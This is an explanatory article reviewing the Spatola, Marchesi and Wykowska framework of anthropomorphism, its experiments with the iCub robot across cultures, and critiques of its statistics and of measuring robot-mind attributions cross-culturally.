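# The integrative framework of anthropomorphism: Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska on culture, personality and the minds people see in robots

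## What is the integrative framework of anthropomorphism, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. People do it to pets, storms, cars and gods, and they readily do it to robots, many of which engineers design specifically to interact with people. The integrative framework of anthropomorphism is a psychological model of why one person sees a robot as something that wants, thinks and feels, while another sees only a machine. Nicolas Spatola, Serena Marchesi and Agnieszka Wykowska, who worked together at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, presented it in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (2022), along with two questionnaire experiments. The model has three levels: a cultural belief at the top, a person's general habits of thought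 in the middle, and the specific mental capacities the person attributes to a robot at the bottom.

The framework was partly a response to confusion over the word "anthropomorphism". Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other, had been using it for several processes as if they were one. Spatola and colleagues argue that there are three related but distinct processes. In mentalization, people explain what a robot does by what it wants or believes. In humanization, they class the robot as more or less human. In spiritualism, they believe it has a spirit. A chess player can say that the program is after her bishop without thinking the program is anything like a human. A mourner at a memorial service for old dolls can believe that a doll has a spirit without supposing that it makes plans. A researcher whose questionnaire combines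 all three processes into one score cannot tell such people apart.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska also thought that the existing theories had a Western bias, because those theories treated humans as the standard for having a mind. In a culture where people believe that humans, rivers and tools share a common essence, a person might see a mind in a robot without comparing it to a human. The paper deals only with this mental side of anthropomorphism, not the physical side, which depends on how human a thing looks.

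The terminology is still unsettled. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) propose using "anthropomorphism" for the human-like qualities that users perceive in robots and "anthropomimesis" for the human-like features that developers design into them. Under these definitions, the integrative framework covers only anthropomorphism, because none of its levels describes the robot itself.

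### Earlier models

The 2022 paper by Spatola and colleagues lists a dozen earlier accounts of anthropomorphism in a table. The first, published by Jean Piaget in 1929, traced anthropomorphism to children's self-centred reasoning. Five of the later accounts matter most to the integrative framework.

In a 1991 review, J. A. Fisher distinguished two kinds of anthropomorphism. Interpretative anthropomorphism means attributing intentions, beliefs and emotions to a non-human agent based on its behaviour. Imaginative anthropomorphism means representing imaginary or fictional characters as human-like. In *The mind behind anthropomorphic thinking*, Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) give the examples of concluding that the cat is hungry because it sits meowing in front of the fridge, and of picturing gods with personalities and interests. Fisher's distinction sorts cases well enough, but it does not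 explain why some individuals or peoples anthropomorphize more than others.

The best-known attempt to explain that came from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. They named three factors. The first is "elicited agent knowledge". People know from the inside what it is like to be human, so this knowledge comes to mind easily when they face something unfamiliar, and they apply it unless they have better knowledge. The second is "effectance", the wish to explain and understand what other agents do, and the third is "sociality", the desire for contact and affiliation. So people should anthropomorphize a machine more when it behaves unpredictably, and lonely people should anthropomorphize more than those with plenty of company. The theory covers when people anthropomorphize and how much. It does not treat culture as a separate level, and culture can only strengthen or weaken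 one of the three factors, so the theory takes what people do when they anthropomorphize to be the same everywhere.

Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal instead asked which mental processes lead people to anthropomorphize, mainly in the case of animals. They distinguish automatic processes, which are fast and effortless, from reflective ones, which are slow and consciously controlled. Lifelike movement triggers automatic processes. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal review an experiment by Kupferberg and colleagues in which participants moved an arm while watching a robot arm move in a different direction. Watching the robot disturbed participants' own movement only when its arm had human-like joints. Reflective processes include reasoning from similarity ("it resembles me, so it feels as I do") and from cultural beliefs about living things. They contrast animist cultures, where people believe that all living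 beings have a similar inner essence in different bodies, with naturalist ones, where people believe that humans and animals share their physical make-up but differ inwardly. People with such different beliefs may reach different conclusions about the same animal.

If, as that dual scheme holds, the attribution is automatic and holding it back takes effort, distraction should increase it. Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*, varied the mental load on participants watching an active robot. Their first two experiments suggested that people start with social reasoning, and that switching to physical reasoning, and so holding back the human-like inferences, uses mental resources. A third experiment suggested that the viewer's goal matters too, since an explicit focus on the robot's intentions biased the automatic process. This account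 explains well why one viewer's judgement may shift from minute to minute, but it doesn't explain why two equally attentive viewers from different places might differ.

Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, rejects the view of most theorists that anthropomorphism is a belief, strong or weak. Epley and colleagues, for instance, regard religious conviction and scolding the computer as differing in degree. Airenti replies that people who scold a car on an icy morning know that it has no mental life. The same person may treat an object as a partner at one moment and a thing at another, and people are not consistent in which objects they choose. They will reproach a lock as readily as a cat. She explains that the person has put the object in the place of someone to talk to, as a helper or an obstacle, and that treating anything as a conversation partner automatically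 involves attributing intentions to it. Culture has a later influence, through the relations that a society encourages. For example, she describes cats as ideal companions in Europe and the United States but not accepted in that role in Korea.

Spatola and colleagues conclude that few of the definitions they reviewed consider culture, and that none allows anthropomorphism to consist of different processes in different cultures. This is slightly unfair to Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal, whose contrast between animist and naturalist premises comes close to allowing it. But they offered the contrast as one part of reflective reasoning, in a review about animals, and did not develop it into a model that could be fitted to data.

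### The intentional stance

The framework also draws on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in a 1971 paper described several strategies for predicting what a system will do. One is the physical stance, which uses physics. For example, we can predict how a ball will move on a slope from the incline, the ball's weight and the friction. Another is the intentional stance, which treats the system as having beliefs and desires. When a person waves at somebody approaching, physics is no practical help in predicting what she will do, and it works much better to assume that she recognizes a friend and wants to greet her. The intentional stance also works on a chess computer, because an opponent can sensibly assume that the machine will try to win.

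Taking the intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour, and someone playing against a computer can take it throughout a game without concluding that the computer has an inner life. In the 2022 framework, mentalization is roughly a person's readiness to take this stance when a mechanical explanation is also available.

### The three levels

Suppose that a viewer sees a picture of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, looking at some objects on a table.

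Animism belongs to the framework's cultural level. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska treat it as a representation of the entire world as animated. An animist may accept, before ever hearing of a robot like iCub, that one spirit lives in the sea and another in the mountain. They insist that animism differs in kind from anthropomorphism, in which people measure other things against humans. In animism, humans and non-humans share an essence that need not be human. They grant that cultures also differ in their media, technology and familiarity with robots, but suspect that historical and religious background matters most.

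The individual level includes the three tendencies, each of which affects how our viewer interprets the picture. She mentalizes if she finds "iCub is interested in the objects" a better description than "iCub is scanning its surroundings." Both descriptions fit the picture, so her choice reflects the kind of explanation she prefers.

A viewer humanizes iCub if she places it nearer to "human" than to "robot" on a line between the two. The idea comes from research on dehumanization, in which psychologists such as Nick Haslam studied how people deny warmth, rationality or agency to others, sometimes seeing them as parts of a machine. Spatola had applied it to robots in an earlier article. Humanization, on this account, means categorizing iCub as close to human, and it leads the viewer to anthropomorphize the robot by attributing human characteristics to it.

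She spiritualizes if she credits this particular robot with a soul or spirit. In a footnote, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska explain that they use "spiritualism" for attributing a spirit to one entity and "animism" for the general view of the world. A viewer might believe in mountain spirits and still doubt that a newly built robot has a spirit. Spiritualism also differs from mentalization in its time scale, since a viewer's reading of iCub's behaviour can change with the next picture, while a soul is supposed to persist, perhaps even after death.

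The lowest level consists of the attributions themselves, which Spatola and colleagues group as intention, cognition and emotion. These concern whether the viewer thinks the robot can act on purpose, think in any demanding sense, or feel anything. Spatola and colleagues treat these attributions as anthropomorphism proper, and everything above them as what leads to it. They add that these three tendencies may not be the only ones.

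### What the model predicts

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska expected the tendencies to have different effects on what people attribute to a robot. Mentalization should affect attributions of intention and cognition more than emotion, because explaining an action mostly means working out a goal and a plan, and because attributions of emotion may depend on different mechanisms. A viewer who says that iCub is interested in the objects has some reason to think it will reach for one, but much less reason to think it would be sad to lose it. Humanization should raise all three attributions, since research on dehumanization links feeling, agency and thought to being seen as human. Spiritualism should also raise all three, because anyone who grants a robot a spirit is relating to it as a conscious subject.

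Animism should affect the attributions only indirectly, through the tendencies. For a single tendency, two equations express the idea:

tendency = *a* × animism + error

attribution = *b* × tendency + *c* × animism + error

The indirect effect of animism is the product *a* × *b*. If, to invent some figures, a viewer who is one unit more animist humanizes iCub by 0.3 units more, and each unit of humanization adds 0.4 units of attributed emotion, then animism adds 0.12 units by this route. With three tendencies there are three such products to add up. The coefficient *c* is the direct effect, whatever animism contributes once the tendencies have done their work, and the authors predicted that it would be zero. (In the first experiment it was not, for emotion and cognition.)

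The wording of the paper is loose at this point. Spatola and colleagues write that culture "would moderate" the processes at the individual level, and in the next sentence that animism has an indirect influence through them. In statistics these are different claims. An indirect influence means that more animist people have stronger tendencies, which in turn produce more attributions; the technical name is mediation. Moderation means that animism changes how strongly one thing depends on another. It calls for an extra term in which the two variables multiply each other:

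attribution = *b* × tendency + *c* × animism + *d* × (tendency × animism) + error

The effect of the tendency is now *b* + *d* × animism, so it differs from viewer to viewer. Two people might place iCub at the same point between robot and human, yet the more animist of them might infer far more about its feelings. The main model has no such term. It uses animism only as a predictor of the tendencies and, where the data show a direct path, of the attributions. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska come closer to testing moderation in their second experiment, where they fit the model separately to Western and East Asian respondents, but the possible moderator there is the region a person comes from, not animism.

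### Are the three tendencies really distinct?

In theory, the distinction between mentalization and humanization is the clearest. People can explain a thing's behaviour by its goals without thinking it human, as they do when playing chess against a computer. *Beyond human-likeness* (2024), a study in *iScience*, gives the distinction some outside support, because socialness influenced people's attribution of mental states to robots more than human-likeness did.

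The distinction between humanization and attribution is shakier. Spatola and colleagues defend it by observing that people can dehumanize humans but cannot "de-anthropomorphize" them. This follows from the definition of anthropomorphism, which covers only non-humans, so it is little evidence of how people think. They also describe dehumanizing people as depriving them of characteristics such as warmth, rationality and agency, which sounds a lot like attribution in reverse. Attribution could also come before humanization. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal distinguish inference from a category ("it is one of us, so it feels") from inference by similarity, and a viewer who first decides that iCub is curious may for that reason move it closer to the human end.

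A similar worry applies to mentalization. Saying that iCub is interested in the objects already ascribes a mental state to it, so we would expect people who prefer such sentences to also attribute more intention and cognition to robots. Dennett offers the best answer. Taking the intentional stance does not commit anyone to a real inner life, so a viewer can find "interested" the more useful description and still deny, when asked directly, that a robot can think. An experiment can then test whether the levels are linked, but only to the extent that respondents keep the useful description separate from their sincere opinion.

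Spiritualism is the least distinct of the three concepts. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska contrast a lasting soul with a passing interpretation of behaviour, but they add that a soul or spirit may indicate a conscious subject or a stream of thoughts, which is close to the concept of mind. They acknowledge as a limitation that spiritualism and mentalization may be hard to tell apart, especially because cultures differ over what "spirit" and "mind" mean.

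Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska also use Fisher's terms inconsistently. Early in the paper, they call animism imaginative and anthropomorphism interpretative, but in the discussion they apply those terms to spiritualism and mentalization, respectively. Neither version quite matches Fisher's. He used "imaginative anthropomorphism" to mean picturing gods and fictional characters as human-like, whereas they say animism does not require human-likeness.

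### Airenti's challenge

Airenti raises a more basic difficulty. The framework starts with a belief about the world and ends with a judgement about a robot, whereas she thinks the sequence starts with a relationship. She argues that people attribute rich emotions to dogs and few to cows because they live with dogs, and that the belief that dogs are special comes afterwards and is often not very coherent. If the same applies to iCub, someone who had spent an hour handing it toys might talk to it as a partner, whatever they believed about spirits in the sea.

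Spatola and colleagues cite Airenti's work for the point that anthropomorphism depends on context. They also concede that the levels in their framework might influence each other in both directions, though they think it unlikely that attributing a feeling to one robot would change a person's general tendencies, and even less likely that it would change the person's animism. But Airenti holds that the attribution needs no belief behind it, a claim their reply does not quite address.

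She also says that anthropomorphism is all or nothing, like a drawing that one sees either as a vase or as two faces, whereas the framework places people on sliding scales. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because a viewer who saw a partner in six pictures of iCub and a machine in seven would average near the middle of the scale even if she was never undecided about a single picture.

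Talking to a robot is still different from answering questions about one. Airenti observes that inconsistencies in people's attitudes to animals appear only when researchers ask for explicit judgements. Participants in the 2022 study gave such judgements about pictures, with no robot present to address. The framework could therefore be right about what people say they believe about iCub but fail to explain how they behave when it is in the room. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's animism, then let them interact with the robot and see whether animism predicts how they treat it.

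## Did the two experiments support the three-level model?

Spatola and colleagues' two experiments supported the three-level model only in part. In both, people who were more animist placed the robot closer to "human", and people who placed it closer to "human" attributed more emotion, intention and thought to it. Spiritualism predicted attributions only in the first experiment, and animism predicted mentalization only in the second.

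### What the participants answered

Participants did everything online, and the only robot they saw was iCub, in pictures.

Spatola and colleagues measured animism with two statements from the Animism Scale for Adults. Ikeuchi (2010), in *Animistic thinking in adults*, developed the scale in Japan with 395 people who had held a memorial service for dolls and 204 who had not. One of the statements is about one god living in the sea and another in the mountain. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they could accept each statement. Spatola and colleagues changed "God" to "Spirit" so that the statements would also suit Buddhists, agnostics and atheists. People answered the two statements very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second.

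Two statements cover only a small part of Ikeuchi's scale, though. She found three components: treating things in nature as gods, treating possessions as parts of their owners, and treating possessions as people. The sea-god statement belongs to the nature component, which has three items according to *Mentalizing, but Not Autistic Traits, Predicts Religious Belief* (Ishii, 2017). Ikari, Sato and colleagues left that component out of their survey of Americans and Japanese in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023) because they thought it too specific to Shinto.

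The researchers measured mentalization with the Instance Task. Serena Marchesi and other researchers created the original version for *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, a 2019 study that sought a baseline for how readily people take the intentional stance toward iCub. It had 34 scenes, each with three photographs and a slider running from a mechanistic description to a mentalistic one. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and looked for items that people answered alike. They kept thirteen scenes, then dropped one because it fitted two groups at once. iCub is with a person in six of the remaining twelve and alone in the other six. People leaned more toward the mentalistic description when iCub was with a person, averaging about 51 on a 100-point slider, compared with about 31 when it was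 alone.

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers used thirteen scenes and changed the scoring. The earlier slider had forced people to treat the two descriptions as opposites, which they had acknowledged was only an assumption. Participants now rated separately how accurately each description fit the scene, from "not at all" to "totally". Their mentalization score was the mentalistic rating minus the mechanistic rating, averaged over the scenes.

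This is an improvement, but subtracting one rating from the other loses information. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 100. A participant who rates "iCub is interested in these objects" 90 and "iCub is scanning the environment" 80 gets a score of 10. A participant who rates them 20 and 10 gets the same score, although the first finds both descriptions apt and the second finds neither apt. Averaging over all the scenes also hides the difference between scenes with company and scenes without.

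Participants rated humanization by moving a slider between silhouettes of a robot and a human. The instructions were to rate how human-like the robot's action was, which is not quite the same as how human the robot is. A participant could think iCub reaches for a toy just as a child would and still see it as a machine.

For spiritualism, participants rated how much they considered the robot to have a spirit or be conscious. The paper gives the wording as "spirit/conscious", which combines two questions, so a participant who thinks iCub is conscious but has no spirit cannot answer properly. Consciousness is also close to what the researchers wanted to predict, since someone who considers a robot conscious will probably say that it can think or feel.

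After the scenes, participants completed the Mind Attribution Scale, rating from 1 to 7 whether the robot could act with intention, engage in higher-order thought and experience emotions. Kozak and colleagues use a similar three-part scheme, in which emotion includes pleasure and sadness, intention includes goals and planning, and cognition includes thought and memory.

Participants also completed a questionnaire on six cultural values, such as collectivism and long-term orientation (a sample item is "Long-term planning is important"). Spatola and colleagues controlled for these values so that they would not mistake an effect of, say, collectivism for one of animism.

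### The first experiment

The researchers recruited 270 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were spread very unevenly across 27 countries. Forty-four lived in Peru and 40 in the United Arab Emirates, while fifteen of the countries had only 26 participants in total. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 224 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an indirect effect made up of two moderately weak links.

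Spatola and colleagues first checked whether the three tendencies were distinct. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two scores go together after removing what they share with other variables, here the third tendency, age and gender. Spiritualism correlated 0.66 with humanization and 0.26 with mentalization, and mentalization correlated 0.21 with humanization. They took this as evidence that the tendencies are related but separate.

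That is convincing for mentalization. It is less convincing for spirit and human-likeness, whose correlation of 0.66 means they share about 44 percent of their remaining variation. Some of this overlap may arise because participants rated both on the same pictures, one scene at a time, so anyone who habitually gives high ratings would score high on both. This problem largely doesn't affect the mentalization score, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels the habit.

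Next, the researchers fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions estimated together. Each regression estimates how much one score changes with another while the other predictors stay fixed. The researchers had put all the scores on a common scale, so a path of 0.3 from animism to humanization would mean that people one standard deviation higher on animism are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher on humanization. The model has fifteen paths: three from animism to the tendencies, nine from the tendencies to the attributions, and three directly from animism to the attributions.

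The table compares the paths that the framework predicts with the ones that were statistically significant. All the significant paths were positive.

| Path | Predicted | Significant in Experiment 1 | Change in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism to tendencies | all three | humanization, spiritualism | mentalization added |
| Animism directly to attributions | none | emotion, cognition | emotion lost |
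| Mentalization to attributions | mainly intention and cognition | intention, cognition | emotion added |
| Humanization to attributions | all three | all three | none reported |
| Spiritualism to attributions | all three | emotion, cognition | both lost |

The first experiment largely supported the predictions for humanization and mentalization. As the researchers had expected, mentalization predicted attributions of intention and cognition but not emotion.

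Surprisingly, more animist people attributed more emotion and cognition to the robot even after the model accounted for all three tendencies. This may be because of a fourth tendency that the researchers did not measure, or because animism and anthropomorphism overlap more than the framework allows. Ikari and colleagues found their animism items so consistent with a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire that they merged the two into one measure. But they used the items about possessions, which are closer to anthropomorphism than the statement about sea spirits.

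The links between the tendencies and the attributions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both sets of questions were about the same robot. The framework's middle level requires general habits of thought, and an opinion of iCub isn't one. In their 2021 study, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska compared scores on the Instance Task with ratings of how much agency a robot has. When participants rated iCub, the correlations were 0.39 for the scenes where it had company and 0.41 for the scenes where it was alone. When a second group of 135 people rated one of two other humanoid robots, NAO or Pepper, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.08. So some of the tendency carries over to other robots, but apparently not much.

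### The second experiment

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 313 people from four countries: 99 from Korea, 54 from Japan, 81 from Germany and 79 from the United States. They chose these countries because earlier studies of culture and robots had focused on them. Prolific had few East Asian members, and they could not find more Japanese participants even though they kept the study open for a week. They used the same measures as in the first experiment.

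Humanization again predicted attributions, and animism again predicted humanization. But spiritualism no longer predicted attributions of emotion or cognition. The researchers suggest this was because spiritualism was now closely tied to mentalization, with a partial correlation of 0.73. When two predictors are strongly correlated, it is hard to separate their effects in a regression, and one may lose its significance even if it matters. The researchers think the same overlap could explain why animism now predicted mentalization.

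This can only be part of the explanation. In the first experiment, spiritualism was nearly as closely tied to humanization, yet it still had significant paths of its own. The overlap itself also needs explaining, because the correlation between spiritualism and mentalization rose from 0.26 to 0.73 with the same pictures and questions. That change is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The cultural differences over "spirit" and "mind" that Spatola and colleagues mention may be one cause. But half of the participants in the second experiment were German or American, and the paper doesn't report separate correlations for the two regions, so we can't tell whether the East Asian half produced the increase.

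The change also complicates the researchers' summary of their results. They propose that people use two kinds of process, categorizing the robot as more or less human and ascribing a mind to it, with mentalization and spiritualism as the two forms of the second. This grouping fits the second experiment. In the first, however, spiritualism was much more closely associated with humanization than with mentalization, so the same reasoning would have grouped spiritualism with humanization.

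The items measuring attributions of intention were only weakly consistent with one another in the second experiment, with an omega of 0.60 (omega is read like alpha), compared with 0.71 in the first. Spatola and colleagues call this part of the scale unreliable and say they will interpret it with caution. Random error in a scale weakens its correlations with other measures, so a missing path to intention is poor evidence that no link exists.

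The framework's main prediction is that animism has an indirect effect. Only the route through humanization had both of its links in both experiments. The route through spiritualism was complete only in the first experiment, and the route through mentalization only in the second. Spatola and colleagues conclude that the three-level framework "seems to be validated", which is fair for the humanization route but overstates the evidence for the other two.

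### Western and East Asian participants

The researchers then split the second sample into 160 Western and 153 East Asian participants. They expected Westerners to rely more on humans as the standard for having a mind, and therefore predicted that animism would lead to humanization in the West and to mentalization or spiritualism in East Asia.

East Asian participants reported slightly more animism (F = 4.40, p = 0.037), and the two regions' averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Region accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in animism scores (partial eta squared = 0.01). Almost all the variation was between people from the same region, so animism in these experiments was mostly a personal belief, which fits poorly with a model that puts it at the cultural level.

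The two path models differed more. Animism predicted humanization among Westerners and mentalization among East Asians. The predictors accounted for 12.9% of the variation in humanization scores in the West and 0.2% in East Asia (R² = 0.129 and 0.002). For mentalization, they accounted for 3.5% in the West and 11.9% in East Asia (R² = 0.035 and 0.119).

This apparent reversal is roughly what the researchers had predicted, but the paper reports no test of whether the paths differ significantly between the two groups. A path can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two paths don't differ significantly, especially in small groups. Both groups here were well below the 224 people the researchers had calculated they needed for the first experiment. The usual test is to fit both groups together, first forcing a path to be equal in the two groups and then letting it differ,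 and check whether the second version fits significantly better.

A rough check, which is not in the paper, is possible from the published figures. If animism were the only predictor of each tendency, the square root of R² would be the size of its correlation with that tendency. For humanization, this gives 0.36 in the West and 0.04 in East Asia. For mentalization, it gives 0.19 and 0.34. Fisher's test compares two correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ from groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people:

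z = (artanh *r*₁ − artanh *r*₂) / √(1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3))

If the groups did not really differ, a z beyond ±1.96 would come up by chance about one time in twenty. The z for humanization is about 2.9, so the regions probably do differ there, but the z for mentalization is only about 1.5, which could easily be chance. The check assumes that all four correlations are positive, and it ignores the control variables, which may account for some of the R². Still, it suggests that only half of the reversal is reasonably secure, namely that animism is associated with humanization in the West and hardly at all in East Asia. Animism may predict mentalization equally well in both regions.

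"Western" may be the wrong label for the link between animism and humanization. In the first experiment, animism also predicted humanization but not mentalization, yet only 79 of the 270 participants lived in Europe, the United States or Australia. Only five lived in Japan or South Korea, so if the pattern is real, East Asia may be the exception.

Spatola and colleagues go further than this when they write that Western cultures "proved to be more anthropocentric". In their conclusion, they suggest that attributing intentions might be a matter of mentalization in the East and of humanization in the West. That suggestion depends on the intention scale, which they had already called unreliable. The paper also doesn't establish whether East Asians see more of a mind in iCub than Westerners do, because it compares the regions' average scores only for animism.

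### Which way the influence runs

The researchers chose the direction of the paths in their model, which all run downward from animism to tendencies to attributions. Participants answered everything in one sitting, so the correlations would look the same whichever level influenced the other. The significant paths therefore show only that the levels are correlated. To support the proposed order, the researchers would need to change one level and measure the effect on the others, or follow the same people over time.

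An established theory holds that influence can run upward, at least from the middle level to the top, though Spatola and colleagues consider that direction less likely. On this theory, people can believe in gods and spirits because they can imagine other minds. Ishii tested it on Japanese students, measuring religious belief partly with the nature-gods items from Ikeuchi's scale. Among 140 students, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding other people's mental states were somewhat more religious (a standardized coefficient of 0.20). Autistic traits, which the theory also links to belief, made no difference. Ishii measured how well students understood people, not whether they preferred mentalistic descriptions of a robot, and his study was also a one-time questionnaire. He interpreted the link as running from mentalizing to belief, whereas Spatola and colleagues interpreted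 theirs as running from belief to mentalization, and neither set of data can show which is right.

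## Can the minds people see in robots be compared across cultures?

Researchers often compare cultures by their average scores. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, for example, reports that Chinese participants scored higher than Americans on anthropomorphism toward a service robot, and attributes the difference to stronger animism in China. Spatola and colleagues doubt that such scores are comparable. They argue that the question "Does this robot have a mind?" means different things in different cultures, so two people can give the same answer and believe different things. The worry is reasonable, but their own East-West comparison is weak evidence for it because it relies on questionnaires with the same problem.

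### One word, two meanings

Spatola and colleagues interpret the East-West split in their second experiment as a sign that Westerners measure minds against humans and East Asians do not. If so, when researchers ask whether a robot has a mind, a Westerner would consider how human it is, while an East Asian would consider whether it can think and have emotions. The two groups would also interpret words such as "conscious" and "responsive" differently. If a German and a Korean both answer that "responsive" fits a robot completely, researchers can't tell whether the two agree or which of them anthropomorphizes more.

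Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska's main example is the Godspeed questionnaire, a common measure of people's impressions of robots. Respondents rate a robot on scales between two opposites, such as "Fake" and "Natural" or "Artificial" and "Lifelike". Even if both words can be translated, the answer also depends on whether the respondent sees them as opposites. Someone who believes that a well-made doll can have a spirit might find a robot both entirely artificial and entirely lifelike. She would have to mark the middle of the scale, as would someone who finds the robot neither artificial nor lifelike.

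Spatola and colleagues also borrow an example from research on time. Europeans tend to picture the future in front of them and Moroccans behind them, which the paper takes to mean that the two groups use the word "future" for different concepts. This example is less convincing, because a Moroccan and a European can picture the future in different places and still agree about which of two events will happen first. A word's associations can differ between two cultures without changing how people answer a question that uses it, so researchers have to test whether the difference affects their answers.

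### Testing whether a scale works the same way

Psychologists call the property they need here measurement invariance. A scale has it if people from different groups who hold the same belief give, on average, the same answers. The usual model for one questionnaire item is:

answer = τ + λ × belief + error

The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the belief. The intercept, τ, is the average answer that people with a belief of zero would give. Suppose a German and a Korean both believe to degree 3 that a robot has a mind, and λ is 1 for both. If τ is 1 in Germany and 2 in Korea, perhaps because Koreans use the word more freely, the German will answer 4 and the Korean 5. A researcher would find a difference between the countries even though the two people's beliefs are equally strong.

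Researchers test invariance in steps. They check whether the same items group together in each culture (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). Equal loadings let them compare how strongly the belief is related to other things across groups. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), for example, introduced a questionnaire on how transparent robots seem to people, in languages including English and German. If its loadings were equal across languages but its intercepts were not, researchers could compare how strongly perceived transparency is related to other things in each language, but could not tell which speakers find robots most transparent.

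Spatola and colleagues' argument implies a more serious failure than unequal intercepts. If "conscious" means something like "human" to Westerners, their answers about consciousness should closely follow their answers about human-likeness, while East Asians' answers about consciousness should follow their answers about thinking and feeling. The items would then group differently or have different loadings in the two regions. The 2022 paper doesn't report testing for this. It reports the items' consistency in each experiment as a whole, but items can be consistent within each region and still measure different things. The paper also doesn't state which language the participants answered in, and Koreans answering in English would raise different problems from Koreans answering a translation.

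Even if a scale passed an invariance test, it might not measure the same thing in every culture. If Westerners took every item to be about human-likeness, the items would still group together, and the loadings might well be equal across cultures. The test is good at finding one or two words that people in one culture interpret differently, but it can miss a similar shift in how they interpret all of them.

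### The argument applied to its own evidence

Spatola and colleagues' comparison of the two regions needs equal loadings, because it concerns how strongly animism relates to each tendency. Their finding that East Asians were slightly more animist also needs equal intercepts. If their questionnaires worked the same way in both regions, at least some questions about robot minds can be compared across cultures after all. If they didn't, the different paths may reflect how people understood the questions, so those paths aren't good evidence that Westerners have a more human-centred idea of the mind.

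Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska could fairly reply that the different paths suggest the words mean different things, but then they can't also take those paths at face value as a finding about Western and East Asian minds. The humanization result is probably the safest, since a slider between two silhouettes depends less on translation than a rating of "spirit/conscious" does. It also held up better in the rough statistical check.

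Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, found that answers to the same questionnaire were related to behaviour differently in two groups. They analysed data from 57 British and 58 Chinese participants, all fluent in English, who rated how far robots have intentions, desires and free will, then played an online ball game with a human player and iCub. Chinese participants who attributed more intention to robots threw the ball to iCub less often (b = −0.09, p = 0.01). There was no such link among the British participants (b = 0.006, p = 0.88). Marchesi and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire's phrase "mind of one's own" may sound like a criticism to people who value the group.

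This is the kind of difference in meaning that Spatola and colleagues have in mind, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between the two nationalities was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers discarded 43 percent of the throws because participants had pressed the key implausibly fast. Both groups might also have understood the phrase the same way but felt differently about independent machines. Marchesi and colleagues call their explanation speculative.

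### Two proposed remedies

Spatola and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, without much confidence in either. One is to translate questionnaires by meaning instead of word for word. They object that some concepts don't exist in every culture, and give the example of a word in Nuu-chah-nulth, an Indigenous language of Canada, that means "powered by a monstrous supernatural porcupine-like creature". But their example suggests that a long enough phrase can convey a foreign concept. The greater difficulty is that translators must know which meaning the researchers want. If "mind" could mean either being like a human or being able to think and feel, the best solution is to drop the word and ask about each separately, in every language. The 2022 experiments partly did this by measuring humanization separately from attributions of thought and emotion.

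The other remedy is to measure people's cultural values and include them in the analysis as covariates, meaning variables whose influence the model removes. This can help if, for example, collectivists give higher ratings to everything. But it can't correct for people interpreting the question differently. If a German's rating of 5 means "quite like a human" and a Korean's means "quite able to think", the ratings are still about different things after the model adjusts them for collectivism. And if collectivism does lead people to see minds in robots, controlling for it hides part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Spatola and colleagues controlled for six cultural values in their own experiments, but this did not settle what their participants meant by their ratings.

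### Nationality or personal values?

The remedy also raises the question of whether researchers should compare countries at all. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2021), in *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is*, criticize robotics researchers for treating nationality as culture. They point out that Manchester and Leeds have different local cultures, and that even within Manchester, supporters of the two football clubs have different norms. Countries also differ in their politics and economies, so a difference between Japanese and American participants may have little to do with culture. A definition based on nationality also leaves out stateless people.

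Lapomarda, Barco and Datteri, in *How does culture shape the perception of social robots?*, add a statistical objection. Geert Hofstede's model of national culture, the best known, began with surveys of IBM employees and describes the average values of whole countries. Applying such an average to one person is an ecological fallacy, since a country that is collectivist on average can still have many individualists. They recommend measuring each person's values with the same scale that Spatola and colleagues used for their controls. They also credit the 2022 study with finding that collectivist participants humanized robots more, but the 2022 paper reports using the values only as controls.

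Roselli, Lapomarda and Datteri (2025) reviewed studies of culture and anthropomorphism toward robots in *How culture modulates anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*, published in *Acta Psychologica*. Most studies found a relationship between the two, but its direction was inconsistent, and a few found none. Results did not vary systematically with how the studies defined or measured culture and anthropomorphism, or with the participants and robots. The reviewers still think the wide variety of methods probably explains the mixed results. Differences in word meaning could produce such a pattern, but so could small samples.

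According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a larger share of people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can experience and express emotions. Yet a survey of 50 studies suggested that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries such as the United States and France. Both findings can be true, since a person can believe that a robot has feelings and still dislike it, but they contradict each other if researchers count both the belief and the liking as "anthropomorphism".

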